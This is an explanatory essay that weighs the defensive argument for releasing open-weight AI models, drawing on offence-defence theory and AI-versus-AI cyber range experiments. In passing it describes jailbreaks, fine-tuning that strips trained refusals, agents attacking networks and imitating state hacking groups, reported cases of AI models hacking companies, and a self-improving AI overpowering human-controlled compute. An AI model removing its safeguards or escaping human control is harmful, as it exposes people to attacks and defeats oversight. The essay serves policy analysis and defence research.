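# Can good AI defend against bad AI? The defensive case for releasing AI models openly

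## The claim that open AI models defend against their own misuse

A company that trains an artificial intelligence model can offer it as a hosted model, keeping it on its own computers and letting people use it over the internet. It can also release it as an open-weight model by publishing the weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Many people call these models "open source", although most developers who publish weights keep the training code and data private. Critics point out that criminals, terrorists and hostile states can download the weights too. Some advocates reply that open release also equips the people who guard against them, that these defenders are stronger, and that open release therefore corrects its own harms.

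Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave this reply its best-known wording in an interview that TIME published in February 2024. The interviewer, Billy Perrigo, asked why he was sure that open release would not end badly if attack turned out to be stronger than defence. LeCun first denied most of the danger, saying that current systems repeat what they absorbed from public text, so someone trying to make a bioweapon could learn nothing from them that Google would not provide. For more capable future systems, he said that society could either keep the technology secret and hope that bad actors never got it, or open it up and let progress run as fast as possible to keep bad actors behind. He favoured openness, which he said would lead to "my good AI against your bad AI."

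When Perrigo asked about a person who deliberately builds a drive to dominate into an AI, LeCun again said that smarter, good AIs would take the bad ones down, as police and armies do. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, which nobody would have in a world of open models. LeCun replied that American police hold a legal monopoly on force, yet many people own enormously powerful weapons. "And that's going well?" Perrigo asked. LeCun said that guns endanger North Americans far more than AI does. Perrigo later singled out this exchange in his newsletter as illuminating. He called himself agnostic about existential risk, but thought that even stupid AIs could be dangerous enough if people implemented them poorly.

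His objection shows that the slogan is incomplete. Open release gives good and bad actors the same model, so the good actors' advantage has to come from something else.

### From the slogan to a theory of power

In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter alongside a new generation of the company's Llama models. As TIME reported, he distinguished unintentional harm, which he expected open models to reduce because more people can inspect them, from deliberate misuse. He expected governments and large institutions to keep smaller bad actors in check by running similar models on more computing power. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, replied that not all large actors are benevolent, and that poor countries with young institutions would face AI-powered attacks without Silicon Valley's resources. Andrea Miotti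 of the campaign group Control AI argued that attackers have the advantage because they need to get lucky only once, while defenders need to every time. He added that a virus can kill within days, while a treatment can take years to reach people.

Two years later, Zuckerberg generalized the argument. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, the essay he published on 10 August 2026, holds that safety comes from spreading power widely enough that people and institutions with competing interests check each other. It relies largely on a thought experiment. One person with the only superintelligent lawyer would win cases without merit, but if everyone had one, courts would work better than they do now. Likewise, one person with a "cybersecurity superintelligence" could break into almost any system, but if everyone had it, the technology would "help harden and update every system" and make them all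 more secure.

The comparison between one owner and universal ownership leaves out the arrangement that most leading companies use, in which very many people have access to a hosted model and the company can watch for abuse. The lawyer example also differs from the cyber example. Both parties to a lawsuit know they are in one and meet before a judge at an appointed time, whereas an intruder chooses the target and the moment and may attack someone who has never thought about security.

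Elsewhere the essay revises LeCun's police analogy to rely on superior strength instead of the monopoly Perrigo described. In a free society, Zuckerberg writes, people have tools that can do harm, but law enforcement and the military have more weapons and gather more intelligence. The essay adds that defenders will sometimes have more advanced models as well, and it asks AI companies to give governments unfinished versions of new models so that engineers can find and fix weaknesses early. This would create a defender-first window, a period in which chosen defenders can use a model before its release to everyone, so Zuckerberg's defence does not rest entirely on equal access. He also concedes that a self-improving AI might use computers so much more efficiently that it overpowers everyone else with a fraction of the world's machines. His remedy is for companies to keep the large majority of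 computing power working on goals that people set.

Meta's own releases were more cautious than the theory. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reported that, on the same day as the essay, the company announced Muse Glimmer, an open model small enough for a personal computer, and a way for developers to use a more powerful model, Muse Spark 1.2. In the same article, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, pointed to at least three recent cases of AI models, including Meta's, hacking other companies, and asked how anyone expected to control something far more capable. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that shared access to open AI matters for protecting things like voting and benefits systems, but wanted it to come from many suppliers.

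LeCun, who has since left Meta to found a company called AMI Labs, made his case again in June 2026 at the United Nations' Open Source Week in New York. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, his keynote dealt mainly with culture and democracy, arguing that diversity of language and opinion suffers if people get all their information through a handful of companies' assistants. He called the dangers of open access "very, very widely overstated" and likened restrictions on it to fifteenth-century limits on the printing press. He made the defensive argument in the conversation afterwards, this time without the slogan or the mention of police. He said that a system that detects weaknesses can also help its user repair them, so the question is whether the good guys are faster, smarter, better and more numerous than the bad guys, to which he answered "certainly yes". He also said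 that such systems carry "their own antidotes" and that countermeasures to a new technology's abuses generally appear quickly.

He still thinks language models are not smart enough to be dangerous, but he now makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where he grants that they can invent a little. Because cyberattacks consist largely of code, his confidence about that threat, at least, has to depend on the defenders.

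### What publishing the weights gives up

Safeguards are measures that make a model or service refuse or block harmful requests. Some are outside the model, such as logs, staff who close abusive accounts, and filters that screen prompts and responses. Others are built into the model by training it to refuse. A hosted model can have both kinds, and users can reach it only through the company's service.

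Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can remove its safeguards. A developer can ship filters with an open-weight model, but as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains, the user can trivially switch them off. Removing the trained refusals takes a little more work. The user continues training the model on examples of the behaviour the developer tried to prevent, a step called fine-tuning, until it stops refusing. Thousands of text models in circulation have been fine-tuned this way. Hosted models are vulnerable too, since users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. But a company that spots a jailbreak on its own service can block it for every user at once.

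The publisher of an open-weight model cannot take it back once people have downloaded it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that websites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a dangerous model, which stops many casual users. But anyone who has already saved a copy can keep it, share it and never install a corrected version.

The properties that make open models hard to protect from misuse come with the ones people want. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists broader access, easier customisation and the ability to run a model locally alongside the developer's inability to monitor use or rescind access. Running a model locally lets a hospital keep patient records on its own machines, but it also lets a criminal use the model without an outside company seeing. Developers can partly address this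 by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that such filtering can resist harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities.

### Attack, defence and the balance between them

The offence-defence balance compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent or limit the attack. The idea comes from the study of war, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) credits Glaser and Kaufmann with an early formal version in 1998. A technology that makes both sides stronger can still tilt the balance, because attackers and defenders need different things from it.

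Computer security shows why it is hard to predict whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. An AI model that finds software flaws, called vulnerabilities, can help an attacker write an exploit to use them or help a defender write a patch to fix them. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that an attacker may need only one critical flaw, but usually has to take several steps after getting in, and each step gives the defender a chance to notice. The update left open how AI would change this balance. In biology, defenders rely largely on medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests), which have to pass through laboratories, factories and clinics before they protect anyone.

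Harm can grow even when the balance shifts toward defenders. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year and 10 succeed. If a new model triples the attempts while better defences halve the success rate, 15 succeed. Each attack is less likely to succeed, but total damage rises because the model drew in people who would not otherwise have tried.

Researchers therefore also assess a model's uplift and marginal risk. Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the model than without it. Researchers can look for it in hacking by running the model in a cyber range, a simulated computer network. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to that already posed by existing tools. Bengio and colleagues warn that small marginal risks from successive releases can add up to a large one.

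### Four premises

Neither LeCun nor Zuckerberg sets out the defensive case step by step. Assembled from what they have said, it needs four premises:

1. Defenders have more resources than attackers.
2. Withholding a model delays defenders more than it delays serious attackers.
3. Access to a model turns into protection that people have actually put in place.
4. The harm that slips through is survivable, and society adapts as it learns from it.

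The premise about resources is the one advocates state most often, as more computing power in Zuckerberg's version and more people in LeCun's.

Whether the premise about delay holds depends on the attacker. If a developer withholds a model, a sophisticated attacker, such as a state agency or a well-funded group, can still obtain strong AI, perhaps by stealing the weights or by using another model or tool with roughly the same capability. Zuckerberg argued in his 2024 letter that most technology companies could not stop China from stealing their weights, so a world of closed models would leave the big companies and America's adversaries with the best AI while startups, universities and small businesses went without. Miotti replied that Zuckerberg's answer to theft is to hand the models over for free. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models give defenders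 the same class of capabilities that attackers can get. An opportunistic attacker, by contrast, has few resources and acts only when a capable tool is cheap and easy to get, so withholding a model may be enough to prevent an attack.

Turning access to a model into protection takes a good deal of work. In cybersecurity, someone has to run the model on their own systems, check what it finds, write a patch and get it installed. Against a disease, someone has to take a candidate drug through testing and manufacture. Zuckerberg writes in his essay that giving people cyber capabilities is how "the long tail of systems" becomes secure, meaning the countless small systems beyond the famous ones. This assumes that the owners of those systems, or somebody acting for them, will do the work.

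The argument depends on the premise that society can survive the harms defenders fail to prevent, since no advocate claims that they will stop everything. Advocates rarely state this premise, but Meta relies on it in its essay when, discussing biological and chemical risks, it promises to adjust the strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge. Nobody can recall published weights, so any adjustment would have to come through later releases, new laws or stronger defences. The promise also assumes that society could still adjust after the first harmful example.

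The defensive case works in a given domain only if all the premises it needs there hold. If one of them fails for attacks on power grids, the case fails for power grids, even if it succeeds for email fraud. Domains differ in how much they depend on each of the four premises. Society can live with defenders who lose fairly often when each successful attack does limited damage, as with most scams, but when one success could kill millions, almost everything depends on stopping it beforehand. A failure of the defensive case would not settle whether to release models openly, because LeCun's worry about a few companies controlling the world's information would remain, and someone could accept more misuse to avoid that.

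### The view that AI often favours the attacker

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) clearly states the opposing position. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, formerly chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They argue that society should spread a dual-use technology, one with both peaceful and harmful uses, when it favours defence, but not when it favours offence and the harm could be catastrophic. They put advanced AI in the second category in two domains.

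In biology, they argue that a cure for an engineered pathogen is slow and complex to develop while the pathogen keeps copying itself, and that many viruses still have no cure. In critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, the problem is "patch lag". Operators may leave known flaws open for years, sometimes decades, because the system can't be interrupted, the software's maker has gone out of business, or other equipment works only with the old version. A novice with an AI that finds flaws automatically would need only one that the operators had missed, while the operators would need to catch them all. They also cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American programme to intercept nuclear missiles, as a reason to doubt that determined spending can reverse such a disadvantage. The programme cost a great deal and never produced a reliable defence.

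These arguments mostly don't dispute the premise about resources. A government could own far more computers than any terrorist group and still have to wait for a vaccine trial to finish or for a water utility to replace its control software. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore conclude that states should keep AI capable of engineering weapons of mass destruction away from rogue actors, much as they control fissile material. They consider the hands-off policy of continued open release, and its assumption that AI favours defence, neither credible nor coherent.

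But they write that frequently updated software, such as Google's Chrome browser, does not suffer from the same lag and can be more resilient. Their disagreement with Zuckerberg about cyberattacks is therefore partly about how much of the world's software is maintained like Chrome and how much like the control system of an old water plant.

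## Whether more computing power lets defenders win

Zuckerberg's version of the defensive case depends on defenders having more computing power ("compute") than attackers, and on that lead deciding the contest. In Meta's 2026 essay, he argues that the lead would be decisive because defenders will use their extra machines to "generate significantly more intelligence from the same models". In practice, that means running more copies of a model at once, or letting each copy work on a problem for longer.

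In December 2023, LeCun made a different claim, about hardware, when he told Wired that terrorists who wanted to misuse open-source AI would need "2,000 GPUs somewhere that nobody can detect", along with money and talent. (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computation.) Business Insider presented the remark as an answer to fears that terrorists could take over the world with open models, and Benzinga's *Here's Why Meta's Chief AI Scientist Is Not Worried About Open Source* presented it as a reason not to worry about misuse in general. Neither outlet reported what he expected the chips to do. A cluster of that size would suit training a large model or running a great many copies of one. But attackers who use published weights can skip the expensive training, and running a single copy takes far fewer chips. Some open-weight models run on a personal computer.

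The remark is still somewhat persuasive when an attacker needs a lot of computing power, since a large cluster is expensive and hard to hide. LeCun added that not even China had the hardware, because of the American embargo on advanced chips. But Benzinga also reported his view that nobody can keep bad actors away from the technology itself. If both claims are right, models spread freely and only chips stay scarce, so a lot depends on how many chips an attack takes.

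Whether more computing power lets defenders win also depends on how much of it the defence needs. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists the growing cost of running frontier models among the reasons AI may come to favour attackers. Defenders have to secure everything they own, while an attacker can spend the whole budget on one target, so high prices can favour attackers even when defenders are richer.

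### When both sides search harder

Theorists used to describe the offence-defence balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, the balance is three to one. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, pointed out that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. They give the example of a country that walls off its border. Half a wall gives much less than half the protection of a whole one, because the invader can go through the gap.

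They found the same pattern in the search for software vulnerabilities. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not found it too. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, the attacker finds a share *a* of them, and the defender finds a share *d*. If the two searches are independent, the attacker can still use 100 × *a* × (1 − *d*) flaws on average. The table below shows how this number changes as both sides get better at searching, first with equal effort and then with a defender who always searches twice as hard.

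| Share of flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws, equal effort | Usable flaws, attacker makes half the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.5 |

Better tools help the attacker at first, because two weak searchers rarely find the same flaw. Once each side can find more than half of the flaws, further improvements help the defender, who leaves fewer flaws for the attacker to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

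The right-hand column is the one relevant to Zuckerberg's claim. Searching twice as hard helps the defender by halving the number of usable flaws at every stage, but that number still rises until the defender has found half of all the flaws. Even a large lead doesn't guarantee safety. If the attacker finds 50% of the flaws and the defender finds 90%, an average of five usable flaws remain, and one may be enough for an attack. To get the average below one against that attacker, the defender has to find more than 98%.

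The model assumes that the system gains no new flaws during the search, that the two sides search independently, and that discoveries rise in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. It also assumes that defenders immediately fix every flaw they find, and the result depends heavily on this. If defenders fix only half of what they find, then raising the share of flaws each side finds from 50% to 90% increases the number of usable flaws from about 38 to about 50, and there is no phase in which more computing power favours defenders.

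Garfinkel and Dafoe show in an appendix that defenders do better if their searches overlap with attackers' more than independent searches would. They suggest that highly optimised tools may find more of the same flaws than people working in their own ways do. This is perhaps the best theoretical argument for open release specifically. A defender who runs the same model as the attacker can repeat much of the attacker's search, and if the two searches were identical, a defender who made an equal effort would find every flaw the attacker found. How much real searches overlap is uncertain. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers seldom rediscover what defenders find, and the most sophisticated study that Garfinkel and Dafoe knew of supported him, though not conclusively. But both studied a period when people did most of the searching.

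New software also brings new flaws, so defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers add them. Bengio and colleagues note that defensive research can speed up attackers too, which raises both *a* and *d* in the model.

Some contests have no second phase. In a simple model of missile defence that Garfinkel and Dafoe use, the expected number of hits is *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*), where *A* is the number of missiles, *D* is the number of interceptors, *P* is the chance that an interceptor hits its missile, and *Q* is the chance that a missile that gets past the interceptors strikes its target. With one interceptor per missile, each 90% reliable, and every surviving missile striking its target, a salvo of 100 produces 10 hits and a salvo of 1,000 produces 100, even though the defender has matched the increase. More spending would eventually favour the defender only if interceptors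 could fill the air so densely that no missile got through, but at that density they would get in each other's way.

Whether defenders can cover every route of attack matters as much as who has more resources. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later work. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) takes up the subject and warns that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. In that case, a better model and more computing power would not be enough for the defender.

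### Layers, speed and repeated attempts

Finding flaws is only the start of most cyberattacks, and an organisation that has missed one may still have other ways to stop an intruder. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models this layered defence. In today's mass attacks, worms and botnets try the same technique over and over, so a target that stops one attempt usually stops them all. AI agents could make each attempt different, and Lohn asks what would happen if they did.

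If each of *n* layers fails with probability *p* and the attacker makes *N* independent attempts, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ. Three layers that each stop 90% of attacks let through 1 in 1,000, so 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of a breach. A fourth layer cuts that to about 10%, and the attacker then needs 10,000 attempts to get back to 63%. Lohn is optimistic because attackers have to multiply their attempts to cancel out a single added layer.

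The odds are worse for society as a whole. If an attacker makes one attempt on each of 1,000 organisations, and all of them have three such layers, the chance of getting into at least one is again 63%, although each organisation faces a risk of only 0.1%. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that cheap parallel attempts make such campaigns worthwhile even when most attempts fail, and that attackers will turn to the "long tail" of niche systems that used to take too much manual work to hack. Zuckerberg uses the same phrase for the systems he expects open models to secure.

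In a second version of the model, layers help even if none of them stops the intruder, because each one takes time to get through and gives the defender a chance to notice. The outcome depends on the ratio between the speed of detection and the speed of attack. If detecting an intruder takes on average as long as getting through one layer, about 1 in 22,000 attempts against ten layers succeeds undetected. If the attacker doubles its speed and the defender doesn't, about 1 in 150 succeeds. If both double their speed, the odds per attempt stay at about 1 in 22,000, but the attacker can make twice as many attempts in a month.

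Lohn doubts that anyone can predict which side AI will speed up more. Many steps are already about as fast as they can be. For example, scans run automatically, and network bandwidth limits how fast stolen files can be copied. Defenders can slow attacks by requiring a person to approve risky actions or by locking accounts, and attackers often go slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

Lohn's results get worse for defenders when attackers learn. In the extreme case, where each layer stops one probe and then stays broken, the attacker needs only two attempts per layer, so 20 layers take 40 attempts to break. The defender then has to detect the attacker before the attack succeeds. In Lohn's example, 100,000 separate attackers each face 15 layers that take 20 tries apiece to break, with a 5% chance of detection on every try. The chance that even one attacker succeeds is under 5%, and doubling the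 number of layers brings it below one in ten million.

A small hospital would find it hard to run fifteen separate layers of defence, each with a fair chance of noticing an intruder. In this model, too, compute helps the two sides differently. An attacker can use it directly to make more attempts. A defender can use it to check more alerts, which allows more sensitive alarms, but adding a layer usually means installing something and getting staff to tolerate it. Lohn warns that each defence may slow work and annoy users, and he offers the model as a starting point for debate. The model also assumes that layers fail independently, which they sometimes didn't do in the experiments that set AI agents against each other.

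### AI attackers against AI defenders

The main experiments come from overlapping teams at Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that builds security agents and supplies its own defensive model. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform where people practise hacking. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical, deliberately vulnerable machines, and each team used one Claude Sonnet 4 agent to attack and another to defend. The defending agent had full control of its team's machine, while the attacking agent was given only the opponent's network address.

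Of the 46 team entries, 25 patched at least one flaw (54.3%) and 13 broke into the other machine (28.3%), a statistically significant difference. But a team can patch one flaw and let an intruder in through another, or patch it in a way that breaks the service. The defensive rate fell to 23.9% when the researchers counted only teams that patched a flaw and kept their service fully available, and to 15.2% when they also required that no intruder got in. Neither figure differs significantly from the 28.3% break-in rate.

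Balassone and colleagues read this as evidence against the claim that AI inherently favours attackers. The evidence is fairly weak because, with only 46 entries, the plausible range for the gap between break-ins and complete defences ran from about 4 points in the defenders' favour to 30 points in the attackers'. The short matches also cut off longer attacks, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) found little offensive success in similar 20-minute matches. The October study gave both sides the same model and the same time, so it tests whether defenders win when resources are equal, which Zuckerberg doesn't need to claim.

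*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports longer contests, in which an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 attacked simulated networks, first undefended and then with AI defenders. On one undefended network of 30 machines, the attacker captured 20 of 30 flags, the hidden tokens that mark a successful break-in. It captured none when every machine had its own defending agent, and none when a single defending agent could administer all 30 machines. The single agent cost $1.31 to run, compared with $63 for the thirty. A lone agent confined to one machine made almost no difference.

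So the number of agents mattered much less than what they had permission to change. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing the value of extra compute, which did not help here. The perfect scores need some caution, though, because the defenders on the larger network set firewall rules so strict that every server became unreachable. The researchers counted captured flags but did not check whether anyone could still use the servers, a test that many of the October defenders had failed.

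The researchers then ran tests on two professional training networks, giving the defenders administrator passwords and a 30-minute head start. With no defender, the attacker took 11 of the 13 machines it found on a company network in about four hours. It used only default or reused passwords and ordinary administrative tools, not software flaws. Against an Opus 4.6 defender it needed twelve hours and took six machines, but it still gained control of the whole domain, the system that manages everyone's accounts. The defender had changed the passwords but left the factory password on the monitoring software. That software had logged the commands used to change the passwords, so the attacker read the new ones in the logs. One oversight defeated two layers of protection that would count as separate in Lohn's model.

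Alias Robotics's own smaller model, which organisations can run on their premises, did worse on the company network. It spotted the attacker in about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6, but then locked itself out of its own machine, and the attacker again took 11 machines. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise their results by saying that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%, but that range leaves out this run.

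On a second network, which modelled a healthcare provider and a government agency for military training, neither defender lost a machine. Opus 4.6 detected the attacker within 32 minutes and blocked it. The smaller model put its firewall rules on the wrong machine and monitored the wrong part of the network, but the attack still failed, mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated logins.

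In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) repeated the contest 20 times in June, ten times on an enterprise network and ten on a military one. The pattern held in every run. Attackers broke into the enterprise network every time, and the military contests all ended in a successful defence or a stalemate, whichever of the two models was defending. In eight of the enterprise runs, the attackers took over Velociraptor, the defender's tool for managing its machines, and used it to issue commands.

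The military result may be due more to the short sessions than to the defenders. The sessions lasted about six hours, whereas in the April study the attacker needed some 48 hours to conquer a military network that no one was defending. Balassone and colleagues reply that the attackers had run out of new approaches and were repeating the same scans well before the end. Opus 4.6 is no longer a leading model, though, so a newer attacker might have more approaches to try.

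The contests suggest that the network's starting condition matters more than the amount of AI on either side. This gives some support to the defensive case, since an open model run cheaply on people's own machines would be enough to protect a well-kept network. It gives less support to the claim that defenders with more compute will win, because the expensive defender lost whenever it overlooked something basic. Defenders in these studies also had administrator passwords and knew that an attack was coming, while many real organisations would have no agent in place and no warning. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that a theory about what happens when both sides invest more is of little use to a company that invests nothing.

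### What the police comparison leaves out

LeCun and Zuckerberg both compare defenders to the police, but computing power helps with only some of what police rely on. Police do have superior resources, but they also have to find offenders and make would-be offenders fear punishment. They are also allowed to use force that others are not, which was Perrigo's objection to LeCun.

More computing power plausibly helps defenders most with detection inside a network. *Deception and Detection*, in *International Security*, argues that automation helps defence more than offence because offence depends on creative deception. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* similarly expects short-term openings for attackers and a long-term edge for defenders. Police also catch people while they are preparing a crime. Meta's essay asks AI companies to help law enforcement identify people who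 try to misuse their systems, but companies can't monitor people who run downloaded weights this way. An operation as large as LeCun's 2,000 GPUs might still show up in chip sales or electricity use.

Deterrence depends on knowing whom to punish. Investigators often identify who carried out a cyberattack by its methods, since established hacking groups have habits. In the June contests, Balassone and colleagues told their attacking agents to imitate five groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea. In the ten runs that succeeded, between 55% and 80% of the agents' techniques matched published profiles of the imitated group. The researchers conclude that an individual could now pass for a state agency. Matching a list of techniques is easier than fooling an investigator who also has payment records or informants. Still, if imitation becomes this easy, a government that relies on methods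 alone may blame the wrong country, and attackers will have less reason to fear punishment.

Spreading AI models doesn't take away a government's power to arrest people. Perrigo's objection is therefore weaker than it looks for criminals within reach of the courts, and stronger for those who work from a country that won't extradite them. The companies and hospitals that do most of the defending can't arrest anyone, and more computing power doesn't change that.

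The comparison also assumes that the stronger side has good intentions. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry replied in TIME that not all large actors are benevolent, and predicted that the most authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to hold on to power and commit injustices. If more machines let a government overpower a criminal gang that uses the same model, they also let it overpower dissidents or a smaller neighbour. In its essay, Meta treats government tyranny as a danger in its own right and says AI should above all empower individuals, but it also says defenders should always hold the greater share of power and resources. Democracies manage the tension between these aims through courts and elections, which computing power does not provide.

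Such states may be able to get strong models anyway, so Chaudhry's point doesn't by itself show that open release makes matters worse. But it limits Zuckerberg's argument to showing, at most, that compute protects people from attackers weaker than their defenders.

### A hundredfold gain in efficiency

In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg concedes that a self-improving AI might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, from each gigawatt of power.

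Suppose the system holds 1% of the world's compute and uses it 100 times as efficiently as everyone else. It can then do slightly more work than the other 99% combined. For a system with 10% of the compute, a tenfold advantage would also be enough. We can judge who is stronger by counting machines only while everyone uses them about equally well.

Zuckerberg raises this as a danger from AI itself, not from human attackers, but the same reasoning applies to a person or government that gets such a system first. His own example shows how a minority of the machines could win, so his remedy of reserving most compute for people's own goals would work only if efficiency gains spread quickly to the rest of the world. The essay gives some reason to hope they would, since it says rivals copy innovations within months, but it also says that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable".

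## Who gains most when a model is released

The defensive case also holds only if withholding a model delays defenders more than serious attackers. Computing power can't protect a hospital or a volunteer programmer without a capable model to run on it. If attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere and these defenders can't, a developer that keeps its model private mostly holds back the people it wants to protect. Researchers debated a version of this question before open-weight models became powerful.

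### When publishing helps the defender

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text-writing model called GPT-2 but held back the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker first and the public later. OpenAI's critics also drew on computer security, arguing that malicious actors could easily build their own version and that defenders need to study an attack to prepare for it.

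Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, replied that these arguments apply better to software flaws than to AI. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Other fields have no such remedy. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete protection was to replace the locks. Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities, but centrifuge designs wouldn't have helped either country protect its own.

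In one framework, how much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, called counterfactual possession, and whether they could apply it. Publication helps attackers most in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. How much it helps defenders also depends on whether an effective fix exists and how much it costs to spread.

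They warn against looking only at the most capable wrongdoers, because a state may be able to reproduce a piece of research that many others can't. Counterfactual possession applies to defenders as well. A company like Facebook, with its own AI researchers, is likely to reach an insight before anyone publishes it. So smaller defenders stand to gain most from open release, provided they can use the model.

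Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason was that AI can imitate people, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. AI models have since become good at finding software flaws, and Shevlane and Dafoe thought that disclosing such flaws often helps defenders more than attackers. Their reasoning therefore supports open release more strongly where software can be updated quickly than for AI in general.

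### Marginal risk and its baseline

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add to what already exists. An analyst names the attacker and the method of attack, describes the existing risk and the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. Its 25 authors, who included people from Meta and Hugging Face, applied the steps to seven studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They said that these six had not, on their own, shown that open models increased the risk, but did not call them wrong.

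They then worked through two cases. For fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable marginal risk, because open image models let people without any skill do what used to take some practice with Photoshop. For automated searches for software flaws, they found a low marginal risk, since attackers and defenders had used automatic tools for years. In the second case, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, neither of which open release can guarantee.

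Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the paper, put the view more bluntly in Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* (May 2024). They had found very little evidence that open language models help bad actors more than closed ones do, and wrote that AI in cybersecurity helps defenders more than attackers. They were judging models of the Llama 2 generation and asked for regular re-evaluation.

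Critics have objected mainly to the choice of baseline. If developers compare each new open model only with the last one, small increases in risk add up. Ten releases that each raise a risk by 10% multiply it by about 2.6. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* compares this to boiling a frog and recommends fixing a tolerable level of total risk before measuring the increments. It adds that stronger defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the comparison with earlier open releases a "slippery slope". Shevlane and Dafoe had already told researchers to disregard the thought that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

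Marginal risk has nevertheless become a standard tool. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) use it to decide how much testing a model needs before release. They work at Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM open-weight models. They ask for the most scrutiny when an open model would exceed the best closed ones and much less when it is well behind, and they want developers to check periodically whether small increases in risk have added up. Agreeing on a baseline remains difficult, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes, and developers often don't say which attacker they have in mind. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their method can't settle a release decision, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or account for the harm of not releasing.

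### What release adds to each group

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) uses equations to analyse who gains from a model's release. The analysis starts with a developer that has finished a dual-use model and must decide how to release it. If the developer withholds the model, sophisticated attackers can look for a substitute, for example by training a copy on a hosted model's answers, buying access through intermediaries or using a foreign release. Defenders, whom Commey treats as a scattered population of software maintainers and organisations, can also look for a substitute, but many have fewer ways to get one, and opportunistic attackers barely look.

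He assumes that each group has a constant chance per unit of time of finding an adequate substitute. A group with a rate of 0.95 a year waits 1/0.95 years on average, or about 12.6 months. The chance that it is still without a substitute after *t* years is exp(−rate × *t*). Releasing the model helps the group only if it is still without one, so the expected capability that release adds by time *t* is

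*q* × exp(−rate × *t*),

where *q* is how useful the model is to that group. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, who wait about 17 months on average. The table assumes that the model is equally useful to everyone (*q* = 1) and that opportunistic attackers find no substitute.

| Group | Added after six months | Added after one year | Added after two years |
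|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Opportunistic attackers | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With these numbers, the premise about delay is true. Withholding the model hurts defenders more than it hurts sophisticated attackers at every date. The gap is modest, though, and defenders would find a substitute first about 42% of the time.

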